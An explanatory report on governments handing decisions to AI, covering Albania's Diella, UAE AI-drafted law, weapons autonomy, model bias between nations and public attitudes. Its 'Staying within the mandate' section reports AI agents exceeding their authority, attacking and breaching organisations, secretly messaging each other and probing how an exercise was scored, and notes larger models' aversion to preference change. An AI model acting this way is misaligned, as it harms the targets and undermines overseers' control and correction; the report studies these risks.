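On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI system called Diella ("sun" in Albanian) as a minister in his new cabinet. It would handle public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, a persistent source of corruption in Albania. Rama promised to move decisions on tenders from the ministries "into the hands of Diella" and make the process "100% incorruptible", according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. Under this plan, the AI itself would have decided which companies received the state's money.

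Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians request official documents. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. anticor.world (2025) identifies the service as Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models. Albania therefore controls the avatar and the website but not the underlying model, which a foreign company could change or withdraw.

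A year after the appointment, there was no sign that Diella had awarded a contract. Reporters from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network could not establish what part it played in tenders. The head of the procurement agency told them that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications, El País reported. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert interviewed by DW, also saw no public evidence that Diella was making decisions on its own. It has been used much more as a chatbot. In November 2026 the government claimed that Diella had handled over 3 million exchanges with citizens and helped issue more than 160,000 documents, according to 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

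The plan for tenders has also become more modest. That month Rama presented a centralised purchasing system in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. He announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for some of the procurement work. In remarks carried in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said that, contrary to what his government had first suggested, anyone with doubts would be able to follow the process and check it by hand. This change is sensible because a company that has lost a large contract will rarely accept a computer's decision without being able to check it.

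Albania's Constitutional Court has since held that Diella is not legally a minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament had asked it to strike down the provisions of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, largely on procedural grounds, and published its reasons a month later. It described Diella as a platform without legal personality that cannot act independently, and held that no technology can create, extend or transfer public powers, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The official or public body that legally holds a power stays accountable for what it does through an AI, according to 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions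 down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

On this reasoning, Albania could not give public powers directly to any AI, including a shared one. But its constitution lets the state delegate powers to international organisations by treaty. Albania could therefore join an organisation that used an AI to reach its decisions, as long as the organisation held the power and took responsibility for mistakes.

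### The investigation of Diella's makers

On 16 December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced that they were investigating the manipulation of tenders at AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, according to the Tirana Times. They accuse senior officials of rigging contracts for a criminal group in return for bribes, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. By August 2026 the agency's director and deputy director faced charges, though prosecutors had not yet indicted them, and the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

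Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and El País reports no sign that anyone had used the platform to break the rules. But according to a *New York Times* article republished by Alfapress, the charges led people to ask whether officials could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. Testing Diella's accuracy would not fully answer that question, because the same officials could change the system afterward.

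Rama's original promise resembled the argument for an independent central bank, but Diella was not independent, because a government agency ran it and the prime minister was responsible for it. An AI that Albania did not control would have constrained the government more.

Albania has accepted this kind of outside control from humans. After a 2016 constitutional reform, foreign observers led by the European Commission monitored the vetting of its judges and prosecutors. The same reform created the prosecutors' office that is now investigating AKSHI. Albania had a strong incentive to agree, since it wanted to join the European Union. Still, its example suggests that a country may welcome an outside authority if its people trust their own officials even less.

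### AI-assisted lawmaking in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has given AI a part in making its laws. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would build an AI system to help draft and revise them. The system would link all federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and data on public services. It would track how each law affected people and the economy, and suggest amendments. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, said this would make lawmaking faster and more precise. The government expected it to cut the time lawmaking takes by up to 70%.

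At that rate, a law that now takes ten months would take three. An AI could plausibly save that much of the time spent finding related clauses and comparing foreign laws. But part of the ten months goes to arguments between people with different interests, and an AI can shorten those mainly by giving people less opportunity to argue.

People still have to approve the text. The cabinet sends a federal bill to the Federal National Council, an advisory body with 20 elected members out of 40. The president and the hereditary rulers of the seven emirates then make the final decision. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed announced that a "National AI System" would also join the cabinet in January 2026, but only as an advisory member.

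Formally, the AI only advises, but writing the first draft gives it more influence than an ordinary adviser has. Officials who receive a finished sixty-page bill will mostly discuss what is in it, and they may never learn of an option the AI left out. If they came to approve the AI's drafts out of habit, they could gradually lose control of the law without deciding to give it up.

By late 2026 the government did not appear to have published figures showing whether the work took 70% less time. Figures on how often officials rewrite the AI's drafts would be even more useful. If officials change most of the drafts, people are still making the law, but if they change almost none, either the drafts are excellent or nobody is reading them closely.

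The Emirates' rulers adopted the system without having to persuade an opposition party or win an election, so their decision is poor evidence of how voters elsewhere feel about decisions by AI. It is also poor evidence that the rulers would accept an AI they did not control. They have spent heavily on their own AI models and data centres, partly to depend less on other countries.

### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

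Nuclear-armed states have been firmest about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), an introduction to a set of studies on AI and decisions to go to war, describes similar pledges by the United States, Britain and France. Erskine and Miller find very little interest anywhere in automating the decision, even though automatic retaliation could in principle deter an attacker.

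A year after the two presidents met, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. It urged nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control and to publish policies committing them to do so. More than a hundred countries voted for it, but four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain and France) voted against it, and the fifth, China, abstained.

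Three of the four opponents had already made their own commitments to do much of what the resolution asked for. They may have disliked other parts of the text, but the vote fits a pattern in which nuclear powers willingly limit themselves but resist limits written by other countries.

The pledges also leave AI a large role, because they require a person to make the decision but do not restrict the advice an AI can give that person. A president who had ten minutes to respond to a warning would have little basis for overruling an AI's estimate that the missiles were 97% likely to be real. Erskine and Miller expect leaders to rely in significant part on AI in such moments and warn of *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a computer's output.

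Governments have hardly discussed this use of AI with each other. Erskine and Miller point out that diplomats have concentrated on weapons and neglected the systems that might advise a leader on whether to start a war. They suggest this is partly because such deliberations are secret and states are reluctant to accept restrictions on their right to go to war. A modest exception came after a 2024 conference in Seoul, when 61 countries supported a nonbinding statement warning that military AI could lower the threshold for conflict.

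### The talks on autonomous weapons

For conventional weapons, the leading military powers have resisted any binding rules. Governments have discussed *lethal autonomous weapons*, which would select and attack targets without human control, for more than a decade. The talks take place under a 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons, which has 128 members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

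The members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, and at least 50 countries wanted a strict timetable for making them binding. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The United States proposed drafting voluntary guidelines over five years instead. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by insisting that observers speak only at the end. It had cut short the biological weapons meeting in December 2025, also over the role of observers.

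Countries in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Most countries supported work on a treaty, but the convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country could block it. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as other countries did to ban landmines in the 1990s, but it would not bind countries that stayed out.

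It is unclear whether any army already uses fully autonomous lethal weapons. Experts quoted by IBTimes UK see no evidence that anyone does, whereas activists told the Los Angeles Times that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts. Both groups could be describing the same drones, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not may differ only in their software. An army could switch a whole fleet from one to the other with an update.

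### How fear of a faster rival leads to delegation

Governments may give decisions to machines they do not fully trust, because they fear being slower than an enemy. Erskine and Miller expect governments to bring AI into decisions on war partly because governments feel they must match their adversaries. They also describe how automatic defences could start a war nobody chose, for example if two countries' underwater drones reacted to each other, or if a system answered a cyberattack by itself.

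Suppose two rivals each have a defence system that can open fire on an incoming attack. If a system acts alone, it has a 1% chance each year of starting a war by mistake. If an officer has to approve, the chance falls to 0.1%, but the response is slower. Over 20 years, the chance of an accidental war is about 4% if both states require approval, 20% if only one does, and 33% if neither does. Suppose also that each state would lose 100 in such a war, and that if only one state drops the approval requirement, it gains 20 from its greater speed and its rival loses 20. These numbers are again only illustrative.

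| Result for the first state | Rival keeps the officer | Rival removes the officer |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the officer | −4 | −40 |
| It removes the officer | 0 | −33 |

Each state does better by removing its officer, whatever its rival does. Both therefore remove their officers and end up with −33, although they would have had −4 if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two governments can reach this outcome even if neither trusts its machine. The spread of autonomous weapons is thus weak evidence that governments trust AI.

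If speed were worth less than about 13 in this example, each state would keep its officer whatever its rival did. A low value of speed may explain why the nuclear pledges came more easily. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate hours after an attack, so it gains little by letting a machine decide in seconds. But an enemy can jam a drone pilot's radio signal, and a drone that needs permission to fire may then be useless.

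A state could also overestimate the value of speed, and AI companies have some interest in encouraging this. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each arranged to supply models for American defence work, and in early 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Erskine and Miller argue that such companies help to create the race they describe. One of their examples is OpenAI's claim that the race for AI would be "effectively over" if American firms could not train on copyrighted data while Chinese firms could. The companies' warnings about China may still be right, but a government should discount them somewhat because the companies stand to benefit if it believes them.

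Speed also has a drawback that the example leaves out. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, whose advice appears in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, thinks an adversary may forgive a human's error more readily than a machine's. After an accidental attack, a government that had kept an officer in charge might find it easier to prevent retaliation.

A shared system could reduce the danger of false alarms by giving both sides the same warning data. In 2000 the United States and Russia signed an agreement to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would monitor missile launches together, but it never opened. The centre would only have established facts, leaving each government to decide how to respond.

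### Whether use at home leads to trust abroad

National AI systems could plausibly prepare countries for a shared one. Officials who have used AI for years know better what it gets wrong and what safeguards to ask for. Albania has already learned that losing bidders need a way to check the result of a tender, and that someone has to be legally responsible for it. A treaty on a shared AI would have to settle both points. Citizens who get a document from a chatbot in minutes may also find official AI less strange.

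Some military work on AI could also be useful between countries. The political scientist Benjamin Zala, who also contributed to Erskine's report, recommends prioritizing AI that helps verify arms control agreements by finding unusual patterns in data. Deeks suggests that the United States and its closest intelligence allies test how their AI systems interact, both as partners and as opponents. Allies that got used to examining each other's systems would have some of the experience they needed to run one together.

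Albania also uses a foreign company's model in its public services, which is a small step towards relying on an AI that the state does not own. But Albania is a close ally of the United States and can cancel the contract, so its decision is weak evidence about whether China would rely on an American model, or the United States on a Chinese one.

The main weakness of the case is that experience at home mostly builds trust in the machine, not in its makers or the other members. A state that is 80% confident in each of the three is only about 51% confident in the whole arrangement. If years of good results at home raise its confidence in the machine to 95%, its overall confidence rises only to 61%. That is still below the 67% that an ordinary state needed in the earlier example, where it could usually leave.

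Greater use of AI could also raise the confidence a state needs before it will share an AI with other states. A government that lets AI advise its generals and write its laws has more to lose if a rival gains influence over the system. If this doubled the worst loss in the example from 100 to 200, the threshold would rise from 67% to 77%. If the state's own AI also made it safer or richer, so that its outside option rose from 2 to 4, the threshold would reach 83%. A state that succeeds with AI at home could therefore become more confident in AI but less willing to share one.

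Failures at home could also do damage, and rivals can invent them. Weeks before the real investigation of AKSHI became public, sources including Evgeny Popov, a Russian television host and member of parliament, were spreading false stories about Diella, according to the Tirana Times. A shared AI would face more false stories, because every country that disliked one of its decisions would have a reason to discredit the AI.

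Courts are a rough parallel. Americans have let their own unelected judges overturn laws for more than two centuries, yet the United States still disabled the WTO's appeal court.

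## Whether AI systems treat nations alike and keep to their instructions

The United States complained that the WTO's judges ruled against it too often and went beyond the powers that members had given them. A government deciding whether to trust a shared AI would similarly worry that it might favour some nations or exceed its *mandate*, the tasks its members had authorised. Researchers have tested for both problems, mostly on general-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots. Nobody designed these models to judge between states, so the results show only what the builders of a shared AI would have to start from.

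### The value of a life in different countries

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to infer how much models value different outcomes. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak, and made them choose "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they put the options in both orders because a model with no preference may answer "A" every time.

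The researchers then gave each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much the model values it, and adjusted these numbers until they predicted the model's choices as well as possible. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability. If the averages are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time. If they differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

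To compare countries, the researchers varied the number of lives in each. The utility of N lives closely followed the curve a·ln N + b, with a and b fitted separately for each country. An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Then about ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

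The researchers inferred a rate of roughly ten to one for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It also valued American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. More capable models tended to have similar utilities whichever company made them, perhaps because they had learned from similar text. If so, states could not get an independent second opinion just by consulting another company's model.

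Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, objected that the test had forced GPT-4o to choose. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose "no preference" every time. When they removed that option, it again ranked some countries above others.

A shared AI that could declare a tie might well treat nations equally. But if it had one rescue ship and two sinking ferries from different nations, it would have to choose, and even a slight preference for one nation could decide who lived. A neutral answer to a direct question is also weak evidence of how a model would act in a long task where nationality was only one detail.

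Retraining can change a model's values. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the votes of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. Another AI model played the citizens, six for each question, using profiles from the US census. The same method could perhaps bring a shared AI closer to world opinion, but governments would first have to agree on which countries' citizens to simulate and how many from each.

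### Advice in a crisis

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models as advisers to governments. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Putting different countries into the same scenarios produced 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the old border or send troops into the disputed area.

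All seven models, which came from American, French and Chinese companies, showed some bias between countries. When choosing between two options, three of them recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. The results changed little when the researchers counted only the scenarios common to all five countries.

It is hard to say which side such advice favours, since a Chinese official could object that it encourages Americans to attack, and an American could object that it is more reckless than the advice other countries get. The researchers acknowledge that foreign policy questions often have no correct answer. They tested only models from 2024, and only in English.

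They suggest putting the same scenarios to human experts. A government would need that comparison before rejecting a shared AI as biased, because the diplomats who would otherwise do the work have biases too.

### Whether models favour the country that made them

A government that fears a rival's influence over a shared AI will want to know whether companies pass on their home countries' sympathies to their models. Companies train a language model in two stages: *pre-training*, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and *post-training*, in which the company shapes how it answers people.

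*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones, before and after post-training. The models read about invented incidents between two real countries, such as one country shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace. They had to say which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers used 28 pairs of countries in English, French and Chinese, and swapped the countries' roles.

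Most of the models were close to neutral about China before post-training. Afterwards, all three Western models had moved against China and three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from nearly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour, and was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China.

Six of the seven models moved the same way, but this is weak evidence on its own, because a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight if each had moved at random. A second calculation, which also counted the size of the shifts, gave stronger support (p = 0.032). The results do not rule out that post-training revealed a bias that was already there. The study also covers only small models, which can run on a single graphics card.

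Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its bias towards China by 56% on one question and 36% on the opposite one, but did not remove it. Qwen even favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland. But when the researchers let it explain its reasoning before answering, its final choices split almost evenly. A shared AI that had to give reasons might therefore be fairer as well as easier to check.

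The language of the question could also affect how a model treats a nation. The French model Mistral disfavoured France in English and favoured it in French, although the English result is shaky because the model rarely put much probability on either permitted answer. If a shared AI behaved like this, governments would have an incentive to file complaints in whichever language favoured them.

More recent evidence suggests that the nationality of a model's maker need not affect every kind of decision. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on 576 requests for help in gaining power or reducing someone else's. They changed the nationalities of the user and the people affected but kept the rest of each request the same.

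The models were slightly more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others. They favored American users, however, when the user would gain power and nobody would lose any. American and Chinese models showed the same tendencies. The models also refused every type of request more often if either the user or the people affected came from China or its allies. In requests that did not shift power, these two effects cancelled out when the researchers swapped the two countries, so the swap made no detectable difference.

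The differences were also small, with refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides differing by at most 1.7 percentage points. But if a shared AI handled 10,000 requests from each side, a gap of that size would mean 170 more refusals for one of them. A state might forgive random errors more easily than errors that always went against it.

An AI that helped every nation dominate its neighbours would treat them equally but protect none of them, and no sensible state would want to share it. The models refused only 41% of requests even when a whole society stood to lose power to the user.

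### Comparing a model's values with a country's

A shared AI might favour no country and still judge everyone by the values of one region. To check for this, researchers often give a model questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and democracy. They convert the answers to numbers, for example from 0 for "strongly agree" to 1 for "strongly disagree". If a model scores 0.3 on a question where one country averages 0.4 and another 0.8, it is closer to the first. Repeating this over many questions shows which countries' answers the model's answers most resemble.

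Khan and colleagues report that early studies of this kind found that models tended to reflect the values of rich, educated Western democracies. Researchers can also ask a model how people in a particular country would answer. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' descriptions of countries with human data on six cultural dimensions. The models placed all the countries close together, near the middle of almost every scale, but the human data looked markedly different. A shared AI with this weakness might underestimate how much a ruling about a holy site, for example, would matter to one of the parties.

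Khan and colleagues had five leading models answer 180 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center as if they came from each of 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. A prompt optimised with software reduced this to 1.9 times. Asking people in another country would generally have been a better way to guess what Nigerians think than asking one of these models.

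### What survives changes in wording

Khan and colleagues also found that trivial changes to a survey could alter its result. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked the model to reply with an option's number instead of its wording. Either change often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore make a model look more or less like a given country just by reversing the answer options.

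The model's task also matters. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they measured stayed stable across seven languages and various rewordings. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated a smaller version of the experiment, with 50 outcomes and five models, but varied the task. Each model chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no other task.

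On average, 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two of these settings. The ratio between two outcomes' utilities typically differed by a factor of about 2.5 between settings. The ranking of lives in different parts of the world was among the least stable. So an AI that passed an exam-style test of impartiality could behave differently when it drafted a ruling.

This rules out precise claims, such as that a model values a Japanese life at exactly ten American ones. Broader findings are more reliable. Trhlik and colleagues found that the ranking of the outcomes barely changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96. *GYROval* (2026) ranked models on two scales of cultural values, and the order stayed more stable than chance would predict when the researchers varied the prompts. Models at the extremes changed rank least, and the language of the questions made little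 difference. Researchers can probably say that one model gives more secular answers than another, but not which country's values its answers match best.

Tests that change only the names of countries also hold up fairly well, because awkward wording affects both versions equally. When Martorell and colleagues swapped two neutral countries, they found no bias beyond chance, which is the expected result if the method works. Bladon and Bent tried three other wordings on two models, and the direction of the bias stayed the same with all three. Khan and colleagues do not claim that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers publish their plans in advance and let others try to disprove the results. States could write both practices into a treaty and insist on tests that use the shared AI's real tasks and document formats.

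### Staying within the mandate

In 2026 several AI systems did things that nobody had authorised. In the most serious known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported in August that the attackers belonged to a group of about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. METR thought the attackers were mainly trying to find out how the exercise was scored.

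OpenAI realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents were probably responsible. A state's right to leave a shared AI would be much less useful if the state learned of a failure that late. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with some safeguards switched off. The model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, The Next Web reported in September 2026. The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3%. Ordinary users would presumably see this less often because the safeguards would be on. Still, the newer model overstepped more than four times as often, so states cannot assume that the problem will disappear as AI improves.

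That same month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. It is somewhat reassuring that the company detected the problem and gave up a release because of it, but a leading developer evidently could not make its newest model reliable in time. Nations sharing an AI might also find it harder than a single company would to agree to stop using it, since those that liked its rulings would have a reason to keep it running.

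These incidents involved agents that could act on computer networks. An AI that only read documents and returned a finding would have far fewer ways to exceed its mandate. It could still answer questions nobody had asked, as the United States accused the WTO's judges of doing.

Even a perfect test record gives limited assurance. If a system completes 3,000 trials without overstepping, member nations can be about 95% confident that it oversteps in fewer than 1 case in 1,000. If it handles 20,000 cases a year, it could still overstep almost 20 times a year. The estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real cases and that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

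States would need to be able to correct the AI when it overstepped its instructions. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed greatly. The researchers say this does not show that current models actively resist retraining. A future system that did resist could prevent states from taking back the authority they had given it, so they would have to test for resistance after every major update.

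### Three impartial ways to divide a vaccine

Even if engineers built an AI that never favoured a country by name and never exceeded its mandate, member nations could still disagree about whether it was impartial.

In a hypothetical case, an AI has to divide 30 million doses of a vaccine among three countries. Large has 200 million people, Middle has 80 million and Small has 20 million. The disease is especially dangerous for 16 million people in Large, 20 million in Middle, where the population is older, and 4 million in Small. The AI could treat the three states as equals, treat all 300 million people as equals, or divide the doses in proportion to the number of people at high risk.

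| Rule | Large | Middle | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Equal persons | 20 million | 8 million | 2 million |
| Need | 12 million | 15 million | 3 million |

Each country does best under a different rule, and each has a respectable argument for it. Small can point out that sovereign states are legal equals, with one vote each in the UN General Assembly. Large can reply that a person's chance of getting a dose should not depend on which country they live in. Middle can say that the doses should go to the people most likely to die without them.

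An AI that followed any of these rules would pass a test that swapped the countries' names, because the rules use only the number of countries, people or patients. The exchange-rate test doesn't settle which rule is right either. It counts a model as biased for valuing lives in different countries unequally, so it already assumes that people, not states, should be treated equally.

Even if all three countries agreed to allocate doses by need, they would still have to define need. If the AI counted the years of life it could save instead of the number of people at risk, it might move doses from Middle's older patients to younger ones in Large. Middle would probably call that discrimination against the old.

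The countries could compromise by averaging the three rules, which would give Large 14 million doses, Middle 11 million and Small 5 million. The European Union does something similar when it requires support from a majority of governments representing a majority of the population. But the countries would then argue about each rule's weight, much as they would argue about votes in any body that governed the AI.

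Once governments had agreed on a rule, engineers could test how faithfully the AI followed it. If the treaty told the AI only to be fair, the AI and the people who trained it would choose the rule, and Large could gain or lose 10 million doses depending on which one they chose.

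## What citizens in different countries would accept

In the vaccine example, people in two of the three countries would get fewer doses than they thought fair, whichever rule the AI followed. A government that joined a shared AI would need its public to put up with such decisions, perhaps for decades. Researchers have mostly asked people easier questions, such as whether they want international rules on AI, whether an AI should help set a budget, and whether they trust their chatbot.

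### Support for international rules

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), Lundgren and Tallberg tested whether people prefer international rules on AI to national ones. They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The study used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between whole packages instead of giving an opinion on each feature. Each package was a proposal for regulating AI, and the proposals varied in three ways: whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Software combined these features at random, so one person might have to choose between international safety rules written by governments and national innovation rules written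 by firms.

Each person made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. A single choice does not show which feature mattered, but over some 128,000 choices the other features balance out. If people choose about 51.5% of the international proposals they see and 48.5% of the national ones, the gap of 3 percentage points is how much being international adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

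The table gives these gaps in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
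| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

People preferred international rules, but this preference was only about a quarter as strong as their preference for safety. The exceptions were the two countries that lead in AI. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans showed no clear preference.

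China officially wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, so the Chinese respondents were not simply repeating their government's diplomatic line when they preferred national rules. They cared much more about having governments in charge than about keeping the rules national. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply that in China, international safety rules written by governments would still win about 54% of comparisons, against 58% for the national version. In the United States, the international version would win about 60%.

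Support for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5 points across the seven countries. But Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for warfare, and Americans again had no clear preference. A shared AI meant to restrain the great powers' armies would therefore have the least public support in China and the United States, the countries whose participation would matter most.

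The online samples contain too few people with little education, especially in Britain, India and South Africa. Only 61% of respondents passed a fairly demanding attention check, but the results hardly changed when the researchers counted only those who passed.

More importantly, the questionnaire described "international" as "rules agreed internationally by many countries". Each government could enforce such rules at home without delegating any authority, so the experiment measures support for regulating AI rather than for letting an AI govern.

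### AI as adviser and AI as sole decision-maker

Experiments on AI as a decision-maker are smaller. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020), an early one, at least concerned an authority that countries share. In April 2019, Starke and Lünich showed 572 members of a German online panel a description of how the European Union divides its annual budget. One group read that politicians decide, as they do now. Another read that an AI system decides alone, and a third that an AI system suggests the budget and politicians pass it. All three groups saw the same budget.

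The participants then rated the process on five-point scales. The table compares the two AI arrangements with politicians deciding alone.

| What people rated | AI suggests, politicians pass | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say | 0.26 lower | 0.49 lower |
| The process is fair and appropriate | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |
| The budget will reach its goals | No clear difference | 0.22 lower |
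| I accept the decision | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |

People were less willing to accept the same budget when an AI alone had decided it. Better results might therefore not be enough to win acceptance, since the AI's budget was no worse. But the differences were fairly small, and participants also rated the existing process poorly. Politicians deciding alone scored only 1.9 out of 5 on whether citizens have a say.

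Participants recognized that the mixed arrangement was highly automated, rating it 4.2 out of 5 for automation, compared with 4.5 for the AI alone. Even so, they were about as willing to accept its budget as one from politicians. A formal vote by elected people seems to have been enough for them to accept it. This makes a gradual shift of authority to AI more likely, since a government could let an AI do almost all the work on a decision and lose little public support as long as ministers signed it.

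*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, similarly found that people are more supportive of AI where it adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, than where it replaces human judgement or threatens rights. But only about a tenth of those studies compared countries, and more than a quarter were about the United States.

People also seem to want to be able to correct an AI's mistakes. In *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, by the Collective Intelligence Project, participants valued the convenience of AI agents that act on their behalf but wanted to keep human judgement and a means of redress. The organisation, which gathers public views on AI, calls these "recoverable conditions". A right of appeal is easy to promise for a chatbot that books the wrong flight, but an AI that rules on a disarmament treaty could make mistakes that no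 appeal would reverse.

### Trust in chatbots and in politicians

Some surveys seem to show that much of the public is already ready for rule by AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that "58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives". The figure comes from the project's Global Dialogues, a series of online discussions and polls that reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries during 2025.

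Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of participants in one round trusted their chatbot and 28% trusted their elected representatives. These were answers to separate questions, so many people may have trusted both. The share who trusted the chatbot but not their representatives must be at least 30%, and could reach 58% only if nobody trusted both.

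Support was lower on the question closer to government, with only 37% agreeing that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives. Agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. Even these people had not agreed to let the AI decide, since someone can believe that an AI would make better decisions and still not want to give it the authority to make them.

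In 2019 a Spanish university polled 2,500 adults in seven European countries. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter would prefer AI to politicians for making policy decisions. Starke and Lünich instead report that 25% were "somewhat or totally in favor" of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. A person could favour that and still want politicians to make most decisions.

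The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* recruits participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research, and they spend 15 to 60 minutes on a discussion platform. People who do this are probably more comfortable with technology than their neighbours. The round that produced the 58% had 1,052 participants from 68 countries, or about 15 per country. With 15 people, the margin of error is roughly 25 points either way, so the data give very little information about opinion in any one country.

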